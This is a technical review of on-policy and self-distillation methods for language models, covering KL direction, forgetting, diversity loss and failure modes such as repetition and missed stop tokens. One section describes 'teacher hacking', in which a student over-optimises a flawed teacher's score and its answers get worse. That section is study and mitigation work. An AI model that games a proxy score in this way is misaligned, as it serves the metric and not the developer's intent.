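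Synthetic document training uses text about the behaviour instead of examples of it. A model writes many documents consistent with the disposition, and the developer trains the target model on them much as in pre-training. For the assistant that should admit ignorance, these might include news reports, interviews and manuals that describe an assistant known for admitting what it does not know. The method relies on the model coming to act as the documents describe. Developers often use it between pre-training and post-training, before the model has fully learned the role of an assistant. Dhoot and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which the effects generalised poorly or were brittle, and the method had little effect on some model families and sizes.

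| Route | What the student trains on | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | Its own answers, with a score for every token | Prompts, and a model that behaves as described when it has the text in its prompt |
| Open Character Training | Pairs of answers, then its own reflections and conversations | Prompts, and a teacher that returns text but not necessarily probabilities |
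| Synthetic documents | Text that describes or reflects the disposition | A model that can write a large and varied collection |

Dhoot and colleagues used neither alternative as a baseline. Their DPO pairs came from worked gambling questions rather than the constitution, so their weak DPO results are not evidence against Open Character Training.

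## Generalisation, forgetting and loss of variety

Training can teach a model the target behaviour and still leave it worse than before. An assistant trained to admit ignorance might do so only on topics like those in its training questions. It might learn to do so on all topics but follow other instructions less reliably, which researchers call forgetting. Or it might give nearly the same answer every time a user asks the same question. A method can avoid one of these problems and still have another.

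### Performance on new tasks

The title of Chu and colleagues' 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, sums up a common view. Shenfeld and colleagues cite the paper as one of several studies in which models trained with on-policy reinforcement learning did better outside the training distribution than models trained off-policy.

How well SFT generalises depends heavily on its examples. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments on risk aversion, replacing some of the SFT questions was enough for SFT to beat the distilled student on Gemma-4-31B, but hardly helped the Qwen models. On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from SFT when they trained on answers from a copy of the model that had seen the demonstrations, rather than on the demonstrations themselves. This closed only part of the gap with on-policy training.

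A comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning also varies several factors at once. Two papers from 2026 isolate two of these factors, whether the student or the teacher writes the prefixes and whether training uses forward or reverse KL, by training students on all four combinations.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses an artificial task that separates facts from procedures. Each fact is a table of 100 random entries that maps two digits to a third, so a model has to memorise it. A procedure is an order in which to apply the tables. The students started out knowing 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, where each step uses the previous result. They could not solve trees, where the model has to finish separate branches and then go back to combine their results. One teacher knew five more tables, and another could solve trees.

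With ordinary on-policy distillation, meaning student-written text and reverse KL, the students learned the procedure but not the facts. Averaged over four models, students of the tree teacher solved 79% of trees whose structure appeared in neither the teacher's training nor the distillation. In a control where the teacher was a copy of the untrained student, students solved 0.7%. Students of the other teacher answered only 13% of single lookups in the new tables and 0.5% of chains of these lookups.

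For facts, accuracy depended on the direction of the KL. Switching from reverse to forward KL on student-written text raised accuracy on the new tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Forward KL on teacher-written text gave almost the same results, 54% and 93%. Reverse KL barely raises the probability of something the student hardly ever writes, as in the example of the assistant that almost never admits ignorance.

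For procedures, the source of the text mattered more consistently. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four combinations on mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter student. The table shows its MATH500 results with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, next to Tang and Yang's results on unfamiliar trees. The tree columns measure, in bits, how improbable a correct worked solution is under the student model, so lower is better.

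| Prefixes | KL | Trees, Qwen3-4B | Trees, Gemma-2-2B | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Forward | 1.15 bits | 13.65 bits | 46.4% |
| Student | Reverse | 1.77 bits | 25.65 bits | 47.4% |
| Teacher | Forward | 2.13 bits | 17.40 bits | 42.1% |
| Teacher | Reverse | 2.40 bits | 28.13 bits | 43.5% |

For either direction of the KL, student-written prefixes gave better results than teacher-written ones in every column. Their advantage also grew as training covered more of each answer. Across the four mathematics tests that Zhao and colleagues used, the two were nearly tied when training covered the first 128 tokens, but student prefixes led by 3.6 points when it covered up to 4,096. One would expect this if training on the student's own text mainly helps with errors that build up over an answer.

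The evidence on KL direction is less clear for reasoning than for facts. The tree columns favour forward KL partly because they measure something close to what forward KL optimises. In mathematics, reverse KL was on average 2.5 points more accurate. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that forward KL scored higher at most checkpoints on science answers graded against written criteria. That comparison also changed how the program computed the divergence, so KL direction may not explain the whole difference.

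Tang and Yang then tried ordinary on-policy distillation on real questions. One teacher had memorised the answers to 809 questions about events in 2026 and got 85% of them right. Its student trained on the same questions, but the student's accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A second teacher had trained on competition mathematics, and its student improved from 17.4% to 23.9% on new problems. There were only 201 problems, so the gain was 13 correct answers. They did not test forward KL here, so the artificial task is still the main evidence for the remedy.

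The SDFT results seem to contradict these findings. Shenfeld and colleagues used SDFT to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. They generated questions and answers from a set of Wikipedia articles totalling about 200,000 tokens.

| | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |
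| SFT on the questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question, such as which countries needed international aid that year, relies on the new facts without naming them. SDFT did better than SFT on both direct and indirect questions, although it trains on student-written text. This is probably because SDFT uses forward KL, the divergence that transferred facts in Tang and Yang's experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice, and Zucchet and Linderman note that the released code uses forward KL.

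*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the teacher's prompt included a record of earlier attempts at a task and the student had to learn the lessons without it. Training with forward KL on the teacher's text recovered 97% and 98% of the record's benefit on two tasks, while reverse KL on the student's text recovered 9% and less than 1%. The paper suggests that the student seldom wrote anything containing the good decisions, so the teacher had little chance to reinforce them. The experiment changed both the text and the divergence, so it cannot show which caused the failure.

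Tang and Yang also tested ToDi, a 2025 method that sets the balance between forward and reverse KL separately for each token in the vocabulary. On Qwen3-4B, it reached 64% on new facts and 86% on unfamiliar trees, about ten points above forward KL on both.

### Retention of old abilities

*RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper led by Shenfeld, compares models that reached the same accuracy on a new task through SFT or reinforcement learning. The models trained with reinforcement learning consistently forgot less. According to the paper, forgetting depends on how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence between them on the new task, rather than on the training method itself. Many different policies can usually solve a task. On-policy updates favour those close to the starting model, while SFT moves the model towards its examples, however far away they are.

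For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly in one style 30% of the time, correctly in a second style 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Ideal reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness removes the wrong answers and keeps the three-to-one ratio, so the model uses the first style 75% of the time and the second 25%. If a developer instead uses SFT on correct examples that are all in the second style, the model learns to use that style every time. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers, is 0.92 nats after reinforcement learning and 2.30 nats after SFT.

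*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) summarises two explanations for why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. Chen and colleagues (2025) identified on-policy sampling as an important reason in controlled experiments. Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to interference between tasks, because SFT updates for one task conflict more with those for another. The two explanations are compatible, since training that changes a model less is also less likely to disturb what it has already learned.

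Thinking Machines tested retention while training an assistant to know the company's internal documents and still follow instructions. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the documents, in some runs mixing in ordinary chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written. They then ran on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, using general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IFEval) |
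|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost instruction following. It also raised the score on the documents by five points, even though this stage included no documents. The model may have become better at answering questions about what it had already learned, but the researchers did not test this. No mixture of documents and chat kept instruction following at its original level. Training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) reduced how much the model learned and did not prevent the decline.

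Instruction following fell even when the training data contained only chat. To investigate, the researchers used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on its own sampled answers. The model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, even though this training should change nothing on average, because the examples follow the model's own probabilities exactly.

The researchers offer a possible explanation. Any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities by chance, so the first update changes the model a little. The stored answers then come from an earlier version of the model, so further training on them is off-policy. In on-policy distillation, a fixed teacher scores the student's current answers, so it can correct this drift.

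SFT does not always cause forgetting. In Nie's experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, mild SFT raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.8% to 51.2% with essentially no loss elsewhere. Aggressive SFT lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43.6% to 36.4%, and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 30.0% to 24.5%. A comparison with badly tuned SFT can therefore make any other method look good at preserving abilities.

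Forgetting becomes more serious when a developer trains one model on several tasks in turn. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With SFT, accuracy on each task dropped once training moved to the next, but with SDFT the model learned all three and kept its earlier gains. They also tried DFT, a variant of SFT that reweights the examples to imitate on-policy training. When they trained on a single task, the model lost some general ability with DFT, though less than with SFT, and little with SDFT.

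Other self-distillation methods do not share this advantage. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares SDPO, in which the teacher is given feedback or a correct attempt, with GRPO. Both methods train on student-written text, but the models trained with SDPO forgot much more, so on-policy text alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. The paper concludes that dense self-distillation can speed up specialisation when the teacher's targets are stable and its token-level scores are reliable, but that developers should not rely on it to protect a model's other abilities.

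On-policy text may not be necessary either. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) proposes grafting, which combines off-policy training with merging the weights of different models. Grafting beat on-policy self-distillation on both the new task and the old ones in all three settings tested: learning from an expert's solutions to problems the model could not solve, learning from the model's own successes on hard problems, and learning new facts. It also did not require generating text during training. When the model learned from its own successes, grafting roughly doubled its accuracy on the new task. All three settings assume that the developer has no access to a stronger teacher's probabilities, so the results do not show how grafting compares with distillation from a separate teacher.

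### Variety of answers

Researchers often measure variety by letting a model try each problem several times. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of success within k independent attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@16 is 50% for the first and above 99.99% for the second. The difference matters when a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one. It also matters for later reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers the model sometimes writes.

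Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied the version of SDPO in which the teacher sees one of the student's correct attempts. They compared it with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. The table gives averages over the four subjects and three runs:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
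|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation was more accurate on a single attempt but gained much less from further attempts. On Olmo, it led by seven points with one attempt and trailed by more than eight with sixteen.

The cause lies partly in what self-distillation aims for. If π₀ is the starting model, c a correct attempt shown to the teacher, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from π₀, the ideal result is:

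$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \propto e^{s(y)/(1+\beta)}, \qquad s(y) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

The score s(y) replaces the reward used in reinforcement learning. It measures how much more likely the model is to produce answer y when given c, averaged over the correct attempts. A program that checks answers gives two correct solutions the same reward, but s(y) is higher for the one more like c. Since c usually shows the model's most common approach, that approach is reinforced the most.

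For example, suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 60% of the time and with geometry 30% of the time. Two thirds of the correct attempts shown to the teacher will then use algebra. Also suppose the teacher gives algebra a probability of 0.90 and geometry 0.08 after seeing an algebra solution, and 0.30 and 0.68 after seeing a geometry solution. With β at zero, the ideal student uses algebra 3.8 times as often as geometry, up from twice as often before training. Ideal reinforcement learning would leave the ratio at two.

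Nicolicioiu and colleagues confirmed the effect in a path-finding task. Qwen3-1.7B had to find a route through a network of words. Each route ran through one category, such as birds or fruit, and some were shorter than others. Self-distillation gave good accuracy on networks like those in training, but it failed entirely on a harder test that blocked some routes, because the model had learned only the easy ones. Showing the teacher more varied solutions from other models did not help. Averaging over three teachers that had each seen a different correct attempt did not help on the science questions either.

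*Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how similar the wording was across several answers to the same prompt, and found that Qwen3-4B's answers were generally more alike after SDPO than after GRPO, especially in biology.

The effect is not universal. In materials science, self-distillation gave Olmo a higher pass@16 than GRPO did, 84.1% compared with 79.6%. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT improved on both the original model and SFT by a similar margin at every k up to 128, but they did not compare it with GRPO. Distillation from a separate, larger model slightly raised the share of AIME'24 problems that the Qwen3 student solved within 64 attempts. But Tang and Yang cite other work in which the model before distillation matched or beat the distilled one when both had many attempts. Nicolicioiu and colleagues limit their conclusion to teachers that are given a sampled solution. A teacher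 given an error message from the student's program may behave differently, because the message applies to whatever approach the student took.

Part of the difference may come from the divergence. Zucchet and Linderman study entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. They prove that after forward KL training has converged, the averages satisfy:

$$\text{student's entropy} = \text{teacher's entropy} + \text{remaining forward KL}$$

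Forward KL leaves an imperfect student more uncertain than its teacher. For example, if the teacher's entropy is 0.50 nats and the student cannot get the forward KL below 0.10, the student's entropy will be 0.60. Reverse KL does not guarantee this and usually has the opposite effect. When Zucchet and Linderman distilled larger Qwen3 models into a student of 0.6 billion parameters, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the teacher or the student had written the text. Switching from teacher-written to student-written text raised entropy slightly, so on-policy sampling did not cause the loss of variety.

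In self-distillation, a drop in entropy can lead to further drops. The teacher is more certain than the student because its prompt contains extra information. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, each drop in the student's entropy also lowers the teacher's. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments with SDPO, entropy collapsed when they used pure reverse KL, and also when the teacher used the student's current weights. SDPO's default settings, which mix forward and reverse KL and update the teacher slowly, prevented the collapse.

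But entropy is an unreliable guide to useful variety. On the science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distilled models had higher token-level entropy than models trained with GRPO, but lower pass@16. A model can vary its wording and still take the same approach every time. Their science experiments followed SDPO's published configuration, so settings that prevent entropy collapse do not seem to be enough to preserve variety in problem-solving.

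Low entropy can also hinder later training. Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on their distilled mathematics students. On MATH500, the student trained with reverse KL on its own long answers fell from about 45% to about 36%, while the one trained with forward KL rose from about 40% to about 45%. They attribute the decline to the first student's low entropy, which limited its exploration. A developer who plans to continue with reinforcement learning may therefore do better with a higher-entropy student, even if it scores lower at first.

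Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, propose adding forward KL to reverse KL only where variety matters. On competition problems, the teacher, Qwen3-8B, had an entropy of at least 1 nat at 18.5% of tokens, compared with only 6.8% for a student distilled with reverse KL. Several next steps are often reasonable at such tokens. Their method uses reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL, computed on the teacher's most probable tokens, wherever the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 nats, which is the case for roughly 15% to 20% of tokens.

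The method raised average pass@8 on six mathematics tests above that of ordinary on-policy distillation, by 1.4 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student, 2.4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 5.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter student. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the gap between the two methods on AIME problems widened as the number of attempts grew. A general bonus for high entropy kept the student's entropy about as high, but gave lower accuracy and no higher pass@8. Adding forward KL at every token gave nearly the same pass@8 as adding it selectively, so most of the benefit for variety may come from forward KL itself rather than from its selective use.

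The method has not solved the problem with facts. When Tang and Yang tried it on their random tables, accuracy on new facts rose only from 10.9% to 13.7%, compared with 54.1% for forward KL at every token. A teacher is confident about a fact it has memorised, so its entropy is low at the tokens that state the fact, and the method still relies on reverse KL at those tokens.

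## How on-policy distillation fails and how to tell

The training loss in on-policy distillation can fall because the student has improved or because it has drifted into text that both it and the teacher can easily predict. A developer therefore has to check the student's answers to find most failures.

### Poor advice after the student's mistakes

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher's predictions for text that the student wrote and the teacher might never have written. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student after the student takes a wrong step. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) credits Xie and colleagues and Fu and colleagues with identifying the problem in 2026.

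Li and colleagues measured how much less the teacher helps as the student's answer gets longer. They took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens to mathematics problems, cut them at several points and had the teacher finish them. Compared with letting the student finish, this raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when the cut came after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points when it came after 16,000. Students often write answers this long when they are already doing badly on the problem, so the decline may be smaller on ordinary answers.

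The same problem appeared in training. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student did best when Li and colleagues limited its answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. Limits of 500 and 1,000 gave it too little text to learn from. At 10,000 and 15,000, accuracy levelled off or fell, and training became unstable late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the student's entropy rose first at the ends of answers, then progressively earlier. Tracking entropy at each position can reveal the problem early, and the simplest remedy is a shorter limit.

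In *Adaptive Pullback*, Liu, Gan and colleagues (2026) look for where in an answer the trouble starts. They found places where the average penalty jumps and stays high while the teacher becomes less confident. Their method scales down the training signal after each jump until the average penalty matches that of the preceding block of text.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a teacher's guidance by checking whether the teacher gives more probability than the student does to the tokens that most often lead to a correct answer. The paper points out that the teacher's probabilities alone cannot show whether its guidance is good. The test requires sampling many continuations from the same prefix, so it takes a lot of compute.

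*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a check on whole answers that takes less compute: comparing the average log-ratio of correct answers with that of incorrect ones. With Qwen3-4B-GRPO as the teacher, the average stayed lower for correct answers, and the student's accuracy fell early and remained low. With Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO, it started lower for correct answers but became higher, and this teacher eventually produced the best student. A poor early result is therefore not enough reason to stop a run. Nor does a good result guarantee success, because Li and colleagues' failed teacher separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as their successful one.

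*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) looked only at the tokens that state the final answer. Qwen3-1.7B wrote one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 500 problems. A 4-billion-parameter teacher penalised 20% of the correct answers and rewarded 41% of the incorrect ones. A 235-billion-parameter teacher penalised about 97% of all answers, whether correct or not.

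Judging a teacher by how it scores final answers is harsh, because a wrong answer can follow predictably from an earlier mistake, as in the frying-pan example from Thinking Machines. This does not explain why the largest teacher also penalised nearly all the correct answers, which Ding and Zhang attribute to the growing mismatch between teacher and student. One remedy, used in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), is to drop answers on which the teacher and a correctness reward disagree.

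### Answers that grow longer while the loss falls

In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics in three student–teacher pairings. At first, accuracy rose and almost no answers were repetitive. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly every answer began to hit the length limit, and 30% to 60% ended in heavy repetition. Accuracy on held-out problems dropped at almost the same step.

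Repeated text is easy to predict, so both models give it high probability. In these runs, repetition raised the teacher's log-probability more than the student's, so the log-ratio was higher on repeated tokens than on others. This had little effect while repetition was rare. After the change, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text and had an average coefficient 4 to 9 times that of other tokens. The updates then made repetition more likely, so each new update trained on more repeated text.

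Averaging over tokens can make such a breakdown look like progress. Suppose a 1,000-token answer differs from the teacher by 0.20 nats per token, or 200 nats in total. If the student adds 6,000 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each, the total rises to 260 nats, but the average falls from 0.20 to about 0.04 nats per token.

Benchmark scores can also hide the problem. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), the student Intern-S2-Preview improved modestly on its tasks while its answers became much longer, more repetitive and more likely to reach the length limit. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the same problems more severely, and its scores fell.

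Luo and colleagues track two rates. The truncation rate is the share of answers that reach the length limit without stopping. The repetition rate is the share of long answers whose last 10,000 characters shrink to less than a tenth of their size under ordinary file compression.

Their remedy adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model and mixes in SFT on complete, well-written solutions. It prevented the collapse and improved average accuracy by 7.2% over ordinary on-policy distillation. *SimpleOPD* also uses a reference penalty, and leaves special tokens out of the loss.

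### Missed stop tokens and tool calls

Some students write too much because training has taught them not to stop. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a mismatch in the markers that end an answer. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, normally ends with an end-of-text marker, while the teacher, the post-trained Qwen3-4B, gives a higher probability to a marker that ends a turn in a chat. When the student stopped with the end-of-text marker, the teacher gave that marker a low probability, which penalised the student for stopping. The student gave the teacher's marker a probability of about one in 100 billion, so it almost never wrote it and could not learn to use it.

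During training, the student's probability for its own end marker at the ends of answers fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Setting the software to accept both end markers made almost no difference because it didn't change the training signal. The fixes that worked changed the probabilities used in the loss, for example by adding up each model's probabilities for all the end markers and treating the total as the probability of stopping.

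Suppose the student gives its own marker a probability of 0.80, while the teacher gives that marker 0.01 and the other one 0.90. The log-ratio for the student's marker is −4.4, a heavy penalty. If the program adds the probabilities of the two markers, it compares the teacher's 0.91 with the student's 0.80. The log-ratio becomes +0.13, so the penalty disappears.

The correction greatly reduced excess length in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models. The two Gemma models listed the same end markers in their settings but gave the highest probability to different ones, so a developer has to check the probabilities as well as the settings. Excess length also has other causes. In the K2-Horizon family, answers grew longer again late in training even after the student had learned the teacher's marker.

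*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes a different case, in which the teacher's signal supported stopping where small students stopped, but there was almost no signal to stop in answers that reached the length limit. Twenty steps of distillation barely changed the probability of the stop token at identical prefixes. Measuring that probability on a fixed set of prefixes can therefore help distinguish a student that has unlearned stopping from one that no longer reaches a natural place to stop.

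Yang and colleagues scored only the token the student had sampled. Top-K matching can also miss important tokens. A list of the student's most probable tokens will leave out an end marker that the student hardly ever uses, and a list of the teacher's may leave out a tool call that the student should not be making.

*When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026) examines the second case, using the teacher's top 32 tokens. The program rescales each model's probabilities for the listed tokens to add up to one, so the loss has exactly zero gradient for the logit of every other token. In the earlier three-token example, suppose token C opens a tool call. The student gives it a probability of 0.4 and the teacher 0.1, and the list contains only A and B. After rescaling, the student's probabilities for A and B are 0.83 and 0.17, close to the teacher's 0.78 and 0.22. The forward KL is only 0.01 nats, compared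 with 0.24 over all three tokens, so training does little to reduce the student's unwanted tool calls.

The zero gradient follows from the mathematics of the loss, but how much damage it does in practice depends on how often important tokens fall outside the list. Song and Zheng mention one solution, pooling the remaining tokens into a single category. In the example, this restores the full 0.24 nats. A developer can also add end markers and tool-call markers to every list, if the teacher's server can return their probabilities, and then count valid, missing and unwanted tool calls to check whether the problem remains.

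### Problems with privileged context

A self-distilled student may refer to text that only the teacher could see. If the teacher's prompt contains a worked solution, the teacher is more likely to write phrases such as "as the solution shows", and the student can learn to write them when it has no solution. The assistant trained to admit ignorance might likewise tell users that it is following an instruction they have never seen.

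*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites work by Harne and colleagues on preferences for the supplied solution. Such a preference could cause leakage, but it does not show how often students mention the hidden text. Developers can check for this by searching the student's answers for references to solutions, examples or instructions that are not in the student's prompt. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible remedy called Purified OPSD, which uses a second teacher that sees only the reference solution to estimate how much of the signal comes from the solution itself, and suppresses that part.

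A student trained to behave without a prompt as its teacher does with it can become less accurate when the prompt is put back. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in 8 of 14 set-ups in *When Context Returns*. In those set-ups, the students got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the prompt.

The table shows three of the set-ups. FrozenLake is a game in which the player has to cross a grid without falling into a hole.

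| | Without prompt | With prompt | Right without prompt, then wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions** | | | |
| Before training | 60.0% | 73.2% | – |
| After distillation | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% |
| With Wang and colleagues' remedy | 74.7% | 75.3% | 1.6% |
| **Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake** | | | |
| Before training | 65.6% | 75.8% | – |
| After distillation | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% |
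| With the remedy | 69.5% | 65.4% | 19.7% |
| **Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B as teacher, FrozenLake** | | | |
| Before training | 0.0% | 10.9% | – |
| After distillation | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% |
| With the remedy | 74.5% | 70.1% | 13.3% |

The last column is harder to interpret for the game, because the models chose their moves partly at random. If Qwen3-4B's results with and without the prompt were unrelated, a win rate of 52.6% with the prompt would give 47.4% in that column by chance. The drop in its win rate is clearer evidence of harm. On the medical questions, the models always chose their most probable token, so randomness does not affect the comparison.

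Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary distillation trains the student only without the prompt, so nothing controls how it behaves with the prompt. Their remedy, no-context anchoring, takes the student's probabilities without the prompt as a fixed target and uses forward KL to train the student to match them when the prompt is present. This adds one pass through the student to each training step.

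The remedy reduced the figure in the last column in 12 of the 14 set-ups, but it can do harm when the prompt still helps, as in the third example. In one set-up, Wang and colleagues also tried training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt, which worked less well. They trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Is a teacher's score "unhackable"?

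Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", which assumes that the goal is to match the teacher. If the teacher only approximates what the developer wants, the student could become more like the teacher while behaving less as the developer wants, much as a policy can over-optimise a reward model.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. They needed a known goal to measure it, so they used the probabilities of Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on Flan-T5-XL's answers, then distilled the teacher into the student for 50 passes through a large set of prompts.

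Tiapkin and colleagues trained a student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers and measured its distance from both the teacher and Flan-T5-XL on held-out prompts. The student kept moving closer to the teacher, but after a while it began to move away from Flan-T5-XL. In ordinary overfitting, the student would also have stopped getting closer to the teacher on those prompts.

Teacher hacking did not appear when either the student or the teacher wrote fresh answers on every pass, so fresh text mattered more than which model wrote it. To test the effect of prompt variety, Tiapkin and colleagues kept the stored dataset the same size but used a fifth as many prompts, with five answers to each. The student matched the teacher almost as well as before, but ended up further from Flan-T5-XL. Storing two or three answers to every prompt reduced the problem, and training for only one to three passes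 avoided it.

This is probably because a student trained repeatedly on the same answers can learn the teacher's particular errors at those prefixes. With fresh answers, it has to learn patterns that hold across many texts, which the teacher is more likely to have learned correctly.

A developer could also detect teacher hacking without knowing the true goal, by plotting the student's distance from the teacher on held-out prompts against training time, both on logarithmic scales. With fresh text, the distance fell along a straight line, but with fixed answers the curve departed from this line when hacking appeared.

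These experiments used small T5 models for summarisation, translation and following instructions, and measured quality as distance from another model. They support training on fresh text, but do not show that a student cannot exploit a teacher's score. The repetition that Luo and colleagues found arose in fresh text written by the student. The usual training loop does not reward or penalise a token for the prefixes it leads to, so a student can improve its average score by moving into text where it easily agrees with the teacher.

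The score is therefore "unhackable" only for a student that matches the teacher completely, including its faults. Before that point, the student's average score can improve while its answers get worse.

### What the student actually learns

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher sees a worked solution to the problem. Ichihara and colleagues replaced it with a solution to a different problem and told the teacher that this example was not a hint. They also tried several other kinds of context. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

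| Context given to the teacher | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 18.7% |
| Solution to the same problem | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5% |
| That algebra solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6% |
| Correct final answer to the same problem, without the working | 15.3% |
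| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| The sum 1 + 1 | 4.3% |

The other mathematics problems also worked better than the correct solutions on Qwen3-8B, raising average accuracy from 20.4% to 41.4%, compared with 31.1% for the solutions. The teacher therefore did not need the solution to the student's problem, and most of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from how a substantial mathematical example changes the way the teacher writes.

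In another control, the teacher was given only the problem, and the student's accuracy fell to 0.8%. A frozen copy of the student with exactly the same input would initially cause no change in the student, so some other difference in the set-up must have had a large effect. The study covers only mathematics and three Qwen3 models, with one training run for each condition.

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result. Qwen3-8B still improved substantially when its teacher saw incorrect solutions, solutions to other problems or general examples of good reasoning. But this can't be true of every use of privileged context. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about the natural disasters of 2025, an unrelated article could not have supplied the facts.

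A separate teacher may not need to know the answers either. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), a teacher with additional post-training helped the student even on a set of problems that the teacher could not solve, whereas a teacher trained in the same way as the student did not help even on problems that it always solved. The paper argues that the student learns where in an answer the teacher is confident and where it spreads probability over several continuations.

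Ding and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B on only the 20% of tokens in its answers that it had given the lowest probability, and replaced every teacher score with a fixed penalty of −0.5. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about as much as it did with scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. A fixed reward of +0.2 made the model degenerate into meaningless text.

Making the penalty larger where the student was more uncertain raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.4% to 48.9%, compared with 32.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. However, the student started with its built-in reasoning mode off. With that mode on, the same model scored 46.6% before any of this training. The penalty also made the student's answers much longer, so it may mainly have brought out reasoning the model could already do.

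The comparison between the fixed penalty and the teacher's scores covers one student, one teacher and one 30-problem competition. Ding and Zhang tested the later version on more models and tasks, but its success does not show that teachers are generally unnecessary. In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Tang and Yang, the same student improved with one teacher but not with another. A fixed penalty cannot explain that difference because it contains no information about the teacher.

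A developer can test whether a teacher is passing on a skill by running the same training with a fixed penalty. In self-distillation, the equivalent control is to give the teacher the context from a different prompt.

### What to log during a run

- **Answer quality:** accuracy on held-out problems, average length, and the truncation and repetition rates.
- **Distance from the teacher:** reverse KL both per token and per answer. A falling average with a rising total suggests that the student is adding easy text.
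- **Entropy at each position:** the values for both models. A rise that starts at the ends of answers is an early sign of instability.
- **Agreement:** the overlap between the two models' top 16 tokens, and the gap between their entropies. In Li and colleagues' failed runs, neither improved.
- **Teacher reliability:** the difference in average log-ratio between correct and incorrect answers and, from time to time, the accuracy of the teacher's continuations from student prefixes of several lengths.
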